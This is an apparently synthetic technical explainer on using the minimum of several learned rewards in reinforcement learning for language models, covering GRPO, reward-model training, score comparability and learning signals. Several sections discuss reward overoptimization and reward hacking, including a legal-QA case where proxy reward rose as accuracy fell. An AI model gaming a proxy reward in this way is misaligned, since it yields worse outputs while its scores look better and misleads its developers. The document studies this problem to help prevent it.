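# Taking the minimum over several learned rewards in reinforcement learning

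## Learned rewards, overoptimization and the minimum rule

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. In a game, the rules determine the reward. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a natural walking gait, so developers learn the reward by training a second model to score attempts. They often have several scores for each attempt, for example from five models trained to predict the same human preference, or from one classifier for accuracy and another for safety. The training algorithm needs a single number, so developers might average the scores or use the lowest one, the *minimum reward*. The effect of using the minimum depends on how training uses a reward and how learned rewards fail.

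### How a policy learns from a reward

The model in training is the *policy*. Given an input x (for a language model, a prompt), it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible output y. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ so that the expected reward J(θ) rises. The usual methods rest on one formula, the score-function policy gradient, which Lambert (2025) derives in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*:

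∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The expectation is over outputs sampled from the policy. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes output y more probable. A training step therefore samples outputs, scores them, and moves the parameters in each output's direction in proportion to its score. The reward only multiplies this term, so the formula doesn't need the reward's derivative. The reward can therefore come from a neural network, a human rater, or a rule that isn't differentiable everywhere, such as a minimum.

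Raw scores make a noisy multiplier. If all rewards lie between 5 and 6, every sampled output gets a push upwards and the good ones get only a slightly harder push. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, and multiply by the difference, the *advantage*. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, takes its baseline from the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. It samples a group of G outputs and computes for each

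A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Four outputs with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Adding 10 to all four rewards, or doubling them, would not change the advantages. If all four outputs receive the same reward, the policy learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this holds no matter how many of the outputs were wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences on prompts where the rewards hardly vary. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division for that reason.

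Many training runs add a restraint that keeps the policy near its starting point. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the KL penalty changes the reward to

R(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. (GRPO subtracts the penalty from its objective instead of from the reward.) An output that has become much more probable than it was at the start incurs a large deduction. The ideal policy under this objective has a simple form: multiply each output's starting probability by exp(R/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.5, an output that scores one point above another gains a factor of e², about 7.4, in relative probability. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. According to Lambert, many projects that train models to reason, with checkable answers as the reward,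 now switch the penalty off entirely.

Best-of-n sampling optimizes without training the policy, by drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest reward. Researchers compare its strength with that of training using the formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) treats this figure as an upper bound on the true divergence.

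### How a model learns the reward

A *reward model* usually learns from preference pairs. A rater sees two outputs to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between their scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An output has a 50% chance of being preferred when the two scores are equal, 73% when it leads by one point and 88% when it leads by two. Training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the scores tie, 0.31 when the chosen output leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one. The network is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number.

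This loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of that prompt's scores doesn't change the loss. A score of 3 from such a model has no meaning by itself, so we can't tell whether it is lower than another model's 2 just by comparing the numbers, which is a problem when taking the minimum.

Classifiers learn from labels on single outputs instead. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a solution ends in the right answer, while a *process reward model* scores each step of the solution. Such a probability can serve directly as the reward, or a formula can convert it first. The choice of formula makes a difference, as Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) found in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier called a discriminator trains alongside the policy and estimates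 the probability D that behaviour came from an expert rather than the policy. Three common formulas are −log(1 − D), log D, and log D − log(1 − D), which give 2.30, −0.11 and 2.20 at D = 0.9.

All three rise with D, but they can train different behaviour. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so every extra time step adds to the total and training favours long episodes. The reward log D is always negative, so training favours short ones. Orsini and colleagues used ten simulated control tasks, five of which had episodes of variable length. In those five, longer episodes went with better behaviour, for example because a robot had not yet fallen over. The always-positive reward did much better than the others on these tasks, but its advantage disappeared when the experimenters corrected for episode length, so a good part of what had looked like imitation was a side effect of the reward's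 sign.

### Overoptimization

A learned reward is a proxy for the quality the developers care about. *Overoptimization* occurs when further training raises the learned reward while that quality falls. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy may score just as highly on new prompts, even though the quality of its outputs has fallen.

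Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. They proved that, across all stochastic policies, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. This standard is demanding because a single such change makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never make that change. Finding out what training does in practice requires measuring the true reward, and collecting enough human judgements to do this is expensive.

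Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round the expense by making the true reward artificial. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, declared its scores to be the truth, and named it the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs in place of human raters. On these labels they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, optimized policies against the proxies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

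- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose its form from runs with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted a run with n = 60,000. More training data for the proxy gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. The KL penalty made the gold score stop rising earlier but did not improve it at a given divergence, much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

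Such a fall in true quality requires errors that favour the outputs that optimization moves towards. Random error alone does not produce it. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Gao and colleagues show that picking outputs with high proxy scores then still raises the gold score, half as fast as the proxy score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that a proxy that is too high by the same amount everywhere ranks all outputs correctly, so best-of-n loses nothing by using it.

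More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used larger models, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192. In their theory, the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed to the optimizer. Once K exceeds about log M, the theory predicts that the comparisons contain no more information for further optimization to use. The predicted dependence on M accounted for 95 to 99% of the variation in peak gold score. The gain grows slowly with data, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

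Accuracy can also decline early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, out of 476, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01, so staying close to the starting model did not prevent the decline. By the end, accuracy on a larger set of 320 examples had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

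In that experiment, results could be checked against correct answers. A gold model is a learned model that makes its own errors, so a falling gold score shows that outputs got worse according to a stronger evaluator than the one being optimized. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) defines overoptimization this way. Human judgement could still differ from both models.

### The minimum rule

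Suppose now that an output has k scores r_1, …, r_k, the *components* of its reward. The mean and the minimum combine them as

R_mean(x, y) = (1/k) Σ_i r_i(x, y)

R_min(x, y) = min_i r_i(x, y)

*GDPO* (2026) describes adding the components and applying GRPO to the total as the common practice for language models. That is equivalent to using the mean, because GRPO's normalization cancels the factor k. With three components, the two rules can disagree about which of two outputs is better:

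| Output | r_1 | r_2 | r_3 | Mean | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.5 |

Training on the mean favours A, while training on the minimum favours B. Whether B is the better choice depends on what the three columns represent.

They may be three estimates of one quantity, from an *ensemble* of reward models that all learned to predict helpfulness, for example. Output A then has one true helpfulness, and at least two of the models are wrong about it. Choosing the lowest estimate is a form of *pessimism*, a deliberately low guess where the evidence conflicts, so that training does not favor an output that only a faulty model rates highly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) named the method *worst-case optimization* in this setting. It gives the basic argument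 that the minimum does not overestimate the true reward as long as at least one model does not. The mean lacks this guarantee because one large overestimate can pull it above the true reward.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) places the mean and the minimum at opposite ends of one scale, which measures how far an adversary may shift weight towards the ensemble's low estimates. The result is the mean if the adversary can't shift any weight, and the minimum if it can shift weight without limit. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses no separate reward model and takes the minimum over the rewards implied by several policies, each trained directly on preference pairs.

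The argument fails for any output that every member of the ensemble overrates. Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors in real ensembles. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* adds that estimating the risk from a shared error requires information from outside the ensemble.

Alternatively, the columns may be scores for three different qualities, or *criteria*: accuracy 0.9, clarity 0.8, safety 0.1. In this case, all three scores can be correct. The mean lets high accuracy and clarity make up for low safety, which is called *compensation*. A designer who wants to prevent this can take the minimum. *C-MORAL* (2026), a paper on language models that redesign molecules to meet several chemical targets, treats the minimum as a logical AND, so a molecule that misses one target fails however well it does on the rest. The justification for the minimum here is a judgement about what counts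 as a good output, which cannot be derived from statistics.

If every score were perfectly accurate, the members of an ensemble would agree on each output, and the minimum would equal the mean. Scores for separate criteria, such as accuracy and safety, would still differ, so the choice between mean and minimum would still matter. Adding a reward model to an ensemble gives another estimate of the same quantity, while adding a criterion changes the goal. In practice, criterion scores also come from learned models, so a low safety score may reflect an unsafe output or a classifier error, and the minimum treats both the same way.

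Designers can take a minimum in several places:

- **Over models.** Each output receives the lowest score from an ensemble that estimates one quantity.
- **Over criteria.** Each output receives its score on whichever quality it does worst on.
- **Over the steps of a solution.** A process reward model scores every step, and the solution receives the score of its weakest step, on the reasoning that one invalid step can sink a proof.
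- **Over tasks or groups.** The designer first averages the policy's scores within each task, or each group of users, and then trains the policy to raise the lowest average. Individual outputs have no minimum reward in this case, and the result generally differs from the average of per-output minima.

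## When scores can be compared: probabilities, scales and offsets

Each of these minima compares numbers from different sources, and the comparison can fail even when every source ranks outputs correctly. A classifier that grades more harshly than the others will tend to have the lowest score, whatever the output is like. Welfare economists met the same problem when they tried to rank policies by their effects on several people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes *level* comparisons (is one person better off than another?) from *unit* comparisons (does one person gain more from a change than another loses?). Ranking policies by the worst-off person requires only level comparisons, while ranking them by total welfare requires only unit comparisons. For component scores, this gives the following rules about the ranking of outputs to one prompt:

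| Change to the scores | Ranking by the mean | Ranking by the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply all components by the same positive number | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Apply one increasing function to all components | Can change | Stays the same |
| Add a different constant to each component | Stays the same | Can change |
| Multiply each component by a different positive number | Can change | Can change |

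A distorted scale therefore doesn't change how the minimum ranks outcomes, as long as all components share the same order-preserving distortion. A misplaced zero in one component can change that ranking, but it doesn't affect a ranking by the mean because it shifts every outcome's mean by the same amount.

### The chance that every condition holds

Probabilities are the easiest scores to compare. A classifier is *calibrated* if 90% of the outputs that it scores at 0.9 really have the quality in question, and likewise for every other score. Suppose that, on the same evidence, an output has probabilities p₁, …, pₙ of meeting n conditions. These numbers don't determine the chance that it meets all of them, but they do limit it:

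max(0, Σ pᵢ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n conditions hold) ≤ minᵢ pᵢ

The upper limit holds because an output that meets every condition also meets the least likely one. The lower limit holds because the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances of failure. If the conditions are independent, the chance of meeting them all is the product of their probabilities.

Three scores of 0.9 can give different probabilities of meeting all three conditions, depending on how the failures overlap. If the same tenth of cases fails all three, the probability is 0.9. If the failures are independent, it is 0.9³ = 0.729. If no two failures coincide, it is 0.7, because three separate tenths of the cases fail. With ten scores of 0.9, the three figures become 0.9, about 0.35 and 0.

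For separate conditions, unlike for an ensemble, the minimum is thus the most optimistic estimate of the chance that an output meets them all. It assumes that failures overlap as much as the scores allow. This can affect which output ranks highest. The minimum ranks an output with scores (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) above one with (0.85, 1, 1). But the second output's chance of meeting all three conditions is exactly 0.85, while the first's could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, and is 0.729 if the conditions are independent.

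Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, used the product instead. They wanted outputs that are good in every respect, but noted that separate reward models don't determine the joint probability without a further assumption. They therefore assumed that, for a given prompt and output, the judgements on each quality are independent. Their reward is the logarithm of the product, which is the sum of the log-probabilities. The assumption could fail if, for example, some raters are strict about everything. Their rejections would overlap, and the joint probability would move from the product towards the minimum.

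Wang and colleagues compare an output with probabilities (0.9, 0.9) to one with (0.45, 0.99). The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), add up to 4.39 for both, so training a policy on that sum favours neither output. The product (0.81 against 0.45) and the minimum (0.9 against 0.45) both favour the first output, which does well on both qualities.

### Scores that only look like probabilities

A number between 0 and 1 need not be a calibrated probability. The output of a discriminator in adversarial imitation learning, for example, depends on the current policy as well as on the behaviour. With equal amounts of expert and policy data, the ideal discriminator gives

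D = e / (e + p)

where e and p are the probabilities of the behaviour under the expert and the policy. If the policy imitates the expert perfectly, D is 0.5 everywhere. A score of 0.5 then indicates complete success, and the bounds on joint success don't apply to it. Overfitting is another source of error. Orsini and colleagues suspected that a discriminator can memorize the demonstrations and give expert behaviour rewards that are too high.

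Language models used as judges can be overconfident too. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a judge model whether a response met each criterion on a list, and used the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its score. With Mistral-7B as the judge on the PointRubric dataset, 94% of the probabilities of "Yes" were above 0.98 or below 0.02. A perfect judge would answer "Yes" for every response that meets a criterion and for none of the others, a difference of 100 percentage points between the two groups. Mistral-7B's difference averaged 71 points, so many of its near-certain answers were wrong.

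If all the classifiers were overconfident in exactly the same way, the minimum would still rank outputs as it would with calibrated scores. But suppose two classifiers rank outputs equally well, and one gives scores from 0.3 to 0.7 while the other gives scores from 0.01 to 0.99. On an excellent output the minimum is the first classifier's 0.7, and on a terrible one it is the second's 0.01. Which classifier sets the reward then depends on how confident each one tends to be, as well as on the output's weakest quality.

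### Applying one transform to every component

For any increasing function f,

minᵢ f(rᵢ) = f(minᵢ rᵢ)

so the transform can't change which component is lowest or which output has the higher minimum. A sum has no such protection. Two outputs with two discriminator scores each show the difference:

| Rule | Output A: (0.9, 0.2) | Output B: (0.5, 0.5) | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of D | 1.10 | 1.00 | A |
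| Sum of log D | −1.71 | −1.39 | B |
| Sum of −log(1 − D) | 2.53 | 1.39 | A |
| Minimum of D | 0.20 | 0.50 | B |
| Minimum of log D | −1.61 | −0.69 | B |
| Minimum of −log(1 − D) | 0.22 | 0.69 | B |

The logarithm stretches differences near 0, so a low score pulls a sum of log D down further. A single high score has more effect when summing −log(1 − D), which stretches differences near 1, but B has the higher minimum in every case.

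Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so a shared transform has no effect on it. Training also depends on the gaps between rewards. Take a GRPO group of three outputs whose minimum scores are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9:

| Reward | Advantage at 0.1 | Advantage at 0.5 | Advantage at 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| log D | −1.37 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| −log(1 − D) | −1.00 | −0.37 | 1.37 |

Training on log D makes the middle output more likely, while training on −log(1 − D) makes it less likely, although the two rewards rank the outputs identically. The transform also affects how much risk the policy should take. A policy that always scores 0.5 has the same average D as one that scores 0.1 half the time and 0.9 the other half, but the steady policy has the higher average reward on log D (−0.69 against −1.20) and the variable one has the higher average reward on −log(1 − D) (1.20 against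 0.69).

With a KL penalty, a transform can change the outcome by a large factor. Wang and colleagues consider two outputs with 99% and 99.9% chances of beating a reference answer. If the reward is the log-odds and the penalty has weight 1, training multiplies the relative probability of the better output by about 10. If the reward is the log-probability instead, the factor is 1.01. They prefer the log-probability partly because a learned reward model is unlikely to tell such outputs apart reliably.

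All of this requires the same transform for every component. If a designer used log D for one discriminator and −log(1 − D) for another, the first reward would always be negative and the second always positive. The minimum would then always equal the first reward, so the second discriminator would have no effect.

### Adding shaping terms

In tasks with many steps, developers often add extra rewards that guide the policy towards the goal, such as a bonus for getting closer to it. Careless bonuses can change which policy is best, for example when a robot earns more by circling than by arriving. Ng and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids this:

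F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after a step, γ is the discount on future rewards, and Φ, the *potential*, is any function of the state. Over an episode, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential is zero at the end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. No policy can change that term, so the optimal policies stay the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other form of bonus may change the optimal policies.

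If every component receives the same F, the minimum at each step also changes by F, and the result still holds. It can fail if the components receive different shaping terms. Suppose a policy can take one of two paths, each two steps long, with no discounting. Path A scores 1 on both components at each step, so its minimum rewards add up to 2. Path B scores 0.5 throughout, for a total of 1. Now add shaping to the first component only, with a potential of 5 at the midpoint of path A and 0 everywhere else. On path A, that component becomes 6 and then −4, which still adds up to 2, but the minimum is 1 at the first step and −4 at the second, for a total of −3. Path B still totals 1, so it is now the better path.

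Mannion, Devlin, Mason and colleagues (2017) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that potential-based shaping does not alter the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. But if a designer takes the minimum of the components' totals over whole episodes, shaping can change which point on that front has the highest minimum, because separate potentials shift the totals by different constants, −Φᵢ(s₀).

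When a language model receives one reward for a complete output, the starting state is the prompt, so the only shaping term left is a constant for each prompt. Reward models trained on preferences add such constants without anyone choosing them.

### The constant that preference training leaves open

Adding any function C(x) of the prompt to a model's scores leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, so models with scores r(x, y) and r(x, y) + C(x) fit the preferences equally well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) adds that uses such as safety filtering need a separate calibration step to turn these scores into probabilities.

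For one model alone, the constant has no effect on the ranking of a prompt's outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues pointed out that it makes the minimum and the median of several models "meaningless". The table below shows two models' scores for three outputs, and then what happens when model 2 has a constant 5 points lower on this prompt:

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Minimum | Model 2, shifted | Minimum after the shift |
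| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −4.8 | −4.8 |
| B | 0.5 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 |
| C | −1.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −4.0 | −4.0 |

Before the shift, output A has the highest minimum and C the lowest, because model 1 rates C badly. After the shift, model 2 gives the lower score on every output, so model 1 no longer affects the minimum, and C has the highest. The shift doesn't change the shifted model's predictions about which output a rater would prefer, so no test on preference pairs could detect it. The constant can also vary between prompts, so one model might set the reward on some prompts and the other model on the rest.

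Penalties on disagreement have the same weakness. Before the shift, the variance between the two scores is 0.16 for A, 0.72 for B and 1.56 for C, so a variance penalty penalizes C most. After the shift, the variances are 8.41, 11.22 and 1.56, and the models appear to agree most on C. The mean still ranks the outputs A, C, B.

Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the constant by adding a penalty to the training loss for each preference pair:

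−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η(r⁺ + r⁻)²

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected outputs, and η is a small positive number. (Their paper prints the penalty with a plus sign, but it should have a minus sign because training maximizes the objective.) Scores of 5 and 4 give a preference loss of 0.31 and, with η = 0.01, a penalty of 0.81. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 give the same preference loss and no penalty. The penalty therefore moves the midpoint of each pair towards zero without forcing the two scores closer together. *Reward Modeling*, part of the documentation for Hugging Face's TRL library, recommends η = 0.01, but the library leaves the penalty off by default. Anyone who builds an ensemble with the default settings has to align the models' scores in some other way.

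The penalty sets zero at roughly the average quality of the outputs in the preference data, so two models trained on the same pairs share a zero. If one model were trained on pairs of excellent outputs and the other on pairs of mediocre ones, their zeros would represent different levels of quality. Reward models trained on labels for single outputs don't have a free constant, and Eisenstein and colleagues combined them without adjustment.

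Wang and colleagues subtracted the score of a reference answer from each reward, so that zero means the output scores the same as the reference. For harmlessness, the references were variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 outputs per prompt from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores as the reference score. After the subtraction, σ(r − r_ref) is the predicted chance that the output beats the reference. Taking a minimum over several such chances is a fair comparison, provided that the references represent equally acceptable levels of each quality.

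Removing the constant can also discard information. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models to select the best 30% of responses from a pool that spanned many prompts. Human raters had scored each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. A random selection would average 2.83, and selections based on the models' raw scores averaged between 3.20 and 3.33. Subtracting each prompt's average reward, measured on a separate set of reference responses, left every within-prompt ranking intact but lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest drops came from models trained on preference pairs, so their constants had carried information about which prompts had better responses, even though the training loss does not determine those constants. This information is useful for filtering a dataset, but not for best-of-n or GRPO,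 which compare outputs to the same prompt.

### Scales and thresholds

Even with aligned zeros, one model's scores may spread from −10 to 10 and another's from −1 to 1. The model with the wide spread then decides the minimum for almost every output that it rates below average. A common remedy is the z-score, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. *DARC* (2026) computes z-scores separately for each prompt and each scoring model before combining them:

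z = (score − mean over the prompt's candidates) / (standard deviation over the prompt's candidates)

Converting scores to z-scores within each group removes differences in offset and scale, but it also removes the absolute level. If four outputs have safety scores of 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00, their z-scores are −1.22, 0, 0 and 1.22. Four outputs with safety scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 get the same z-scores. In the safe group, a trivial difference can now make safety an output's lowest component. In the dangerous group, the least dangerous output gets a high z-score even though it is still dangerous. This may be acceptable for an ensemble, because the models estimate the same quantity and ought to have similar spreads, but it defeats the purpose of taking the minimum over separate criteria.

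Min–max rescaling, which maps each component's lowest possible score to 0 and its highest to 1, keeps the level, but the designer must know each range in advance. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) avoids this requirement by scoring each output against the others in its batch, with a setting that controls how far the result depends on rank alone. The two methods reached similar trade-offs in the paper's tests, which paired helpfulness with harmlessness and with humour. Those tests did not involve a minimum, which is more sensitive to a loss of level.

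A designer can also choose a threshold tᵢ for each component, the lowest acceptable score, and take the minimum of the margins rᵢ − tᵢ. The minimum is zero or more exactly when the output meets every threshold. Multiplying one component's margin by 10 would not change its sign, so the sign of the minimum is reliable even when the components use different units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of information a *zero comparison*. The size of the minimum, which training also uses, still depends on the units.

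The choice of threshold needs evidence. Fan and colleagues found that zero is an unreliable threshold for a judge's log-odds, even though it separates "Yes" from "No". They measured how often the average score put all of a prompt's candidate responses in the correct order. With the larger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, on the RubricHub-6 dataset, raising all negative scores to zero reduced this rate from 37.0% to 19.7%. Most of a prompt's scores can fall on one side of zero, and setting them all to zero discards the differences between them.

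### Equal weights with unequal influence

Fan and colleagues were investigating what happens when a designer gives every criterion the same weight. They define a criterion's *reward gain* as the difference between the judge's average score for responses that meet the criterion and its average score for responses that don't:

Δₖ = E[Dₖ | criterion k met] − E[Dₖ | criterion k not met]

When the reward is the average of K criterion scores, meeting criterion k raises it by Δₖ/K on average, where Δₖ is the criterion's gain. A criterion with a gain of 20 therefore has ten times the influence of one with a gain of 2. For Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9.

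The obvious correction is to shift and rescale each criterion so that unmet criteria average 0 and met ones average 1. Fan and colleagues did this using the correct labels, which a designer would not normally have. The proportion of groups in exactly the right order fell in all four tests:

| Judge | Dataset | Original scores | Equal gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | PointRubric | 75.30% | 70.26% |
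| Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6 | 14.87% | 12.39% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PointRubric | 84.89% | 79.14% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6 | 36.99% | 21.95% |

Unequal gains did cause errors. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the original scores correctly ordered 99.0% of pairs in which the imbalance favoured the better response, but only 86.4% of those in which it favoured the worse one. The correction replaced these errors with others, because dividing by a small gain magnifies the random error in that criterion's scores. Suppose one criterion has a gain of 20 and errors with a standard deviation of 2, while another has a gain of 2 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. After rescaling, the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.5, so the less informative criterion has become the noisier one.

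All of these figures are for averages, and the study determines the correct order by how many criteria each response meets. The minimum ranks responses by their worst criterion, so the percentages don't show how rescaling would affect it. The case for rescaling is stronger for the minimum in one respect, because a criterion's average score when unmet can determine which criterion is lowest, but cancels out in a comparison of two averages.

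The magnified errors carry over and may do more harm. In the example above, if the errors are normally distributed, a response that meets the noisy criterion will still score below 0.5 on it 16% of the time. Averaging over ten criteria would reduce each such error to a tenth of its size, but the minimum keeps the full error whenever that criterion has the lowest score.

Fan and colleagues' remedy was to clip all scores to a shared interval, estimated separately for each group of responses. This raised the proportion of correctly ordered groups in all four tests, for example from 37.0% to 42.1% with Qwen3.6-27B on RubricHub-6. Clipping would not help a designer who uses the minimum, because it applies the same function to every criterion and never reverses the order of two scores. It can therefore create ties between minimum rewards but can't correct the order of two responses that the minimum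 ranks wrongly.

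## What the minimum does to the learning signal

Taking the minimum of three scores discards two of them. The effect on what the policy can learn depends on how training uses the minimum as a reward. Some methods differentiate the reward itself, while policy-gradient methods such as GRPO only multiply by it.

### Differentiating the minimum

Direct differentiation is possible when the output consists of continuous numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and every score is a differentiable function of them. If component j is strictly the lowest, a small change to the output leaves it the lowest, so

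∇ minᵢ rᵢ(y) = ∇ rⱼ(y)

Components above the minimum receive no gradient, even if a small change would improve them a lot. Where components tie for the minimum, there is no single gradient but a set of *subgradients*, which contains the gradients of the tied components and every weighted average of them. A small step from a tie raises the minimum only if it raises all the tied components.

This can make training alternate between improving one reward and improving the other. Suppose r₁ = x and r₂ = 1 − x, so the minimum is highest at x = 0.5. The gradient of the minimum is +1 below that point and −1 above it. Starting from x = 0.35 with a step size of 0.2, x moves to 0.55, then back to 0.35, and keeps alternating. Each step improves whichever reward is lower, but x never reaches 0.5 unless the steps get smaller.

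Alternation can also occur when both components could improve together. Take two parameters, a and b, with r₁ = 2a − b and r₂ = 2b − a. From a = b = 0, a step of size 0.1 along the gradient of r₁ gives r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = −0.4. The next step follows the gradient of r₂ and brings both components to 0.1. The minimum has risen from 0 to 0.1, but it fell to −0.4 on the way. A single step along the sum of the two gradients would have reached the same point.

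*Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) describes how much the kink can slow optimization in the mirror-image problem of minimizing the largest of several losses. If the losses are convex, subgradient methods can need on the order of 1/ε² steps to get within ε of the best value, compared with 1/ε for a smooth objective. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 steps in the worst case instead of 100. Smooth approximations such as the one in *C-MORAL* remove the kink by giving every component some of the gradient and the lowest component the most.

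### Rewarding sampled outputs

The minimum affects learning through the reward it gives each sampled output. Raising an output's lowest score raises its reward until another score becomes the lowest, but raising any other score leaves the reward unchanged. An output with scores (0.9, 0.9, 0.2) gets the same reward as one with (0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The minimum has a kink where the lowest scores tie, but this causes no difficulty because policy-gradient training doesn't need the reward's derivative.

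Here is a GRPO group of three outputs under both rules:

| Output | Scores | Minimum | Advantage from minimum | Mean | Advantage from mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (0.9, 0.9, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| B | (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | 1.22 | 0.30 | −1.41 |
| C | (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.1 | −1.22 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Training on the minimum makes the uniformly mediocre output B more likely, while training on the mean makes B less likely and the other two more likely. Favoring B might be justified if the third component were safety and the gap between 0.2 and 0.3 were real, but a minimum of 0.3 may still be unacceptable.

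Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, minima of 0.200, 0.201 and 0.199 would give the same advantages as minima of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that this matters when rewards are noisy and close together. Without the division, a policy trained on a preference-based reward model produced better and more varied outputs. With sparse, exact rewards, the division made little difference.

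The advantage applies to the whole output, so training makes every part of C less likely, including the parts that earned two scores of 0.9. The advantage doesn't identify which reward component determined it. The policy has to learn this from many comparisons, as the irrelevant differences between outputs average out.

### All-or-nothing rewards

If every component is scored 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, the minimum is a logical AND. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for language models, uses such a reward to teach instruction following. Its data includes 14,000 prompts, each with several constraints that Python functions can check, such as length limits and required keywords.

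Suppose there are eight independent criteria and the policy meets each one 70% of the time. Only 5.8% of its outputs (0.7⁸) meet all eight. A GRPO group of eight outputs then has a 62% chance of containing no success ((1 − 0.058)⁸). Such a group contributes no gradient, because the minimum gives every output a reward of 0. If the reward were the share of criteria met, fewer than one group in 10,000 would have identical rewards.

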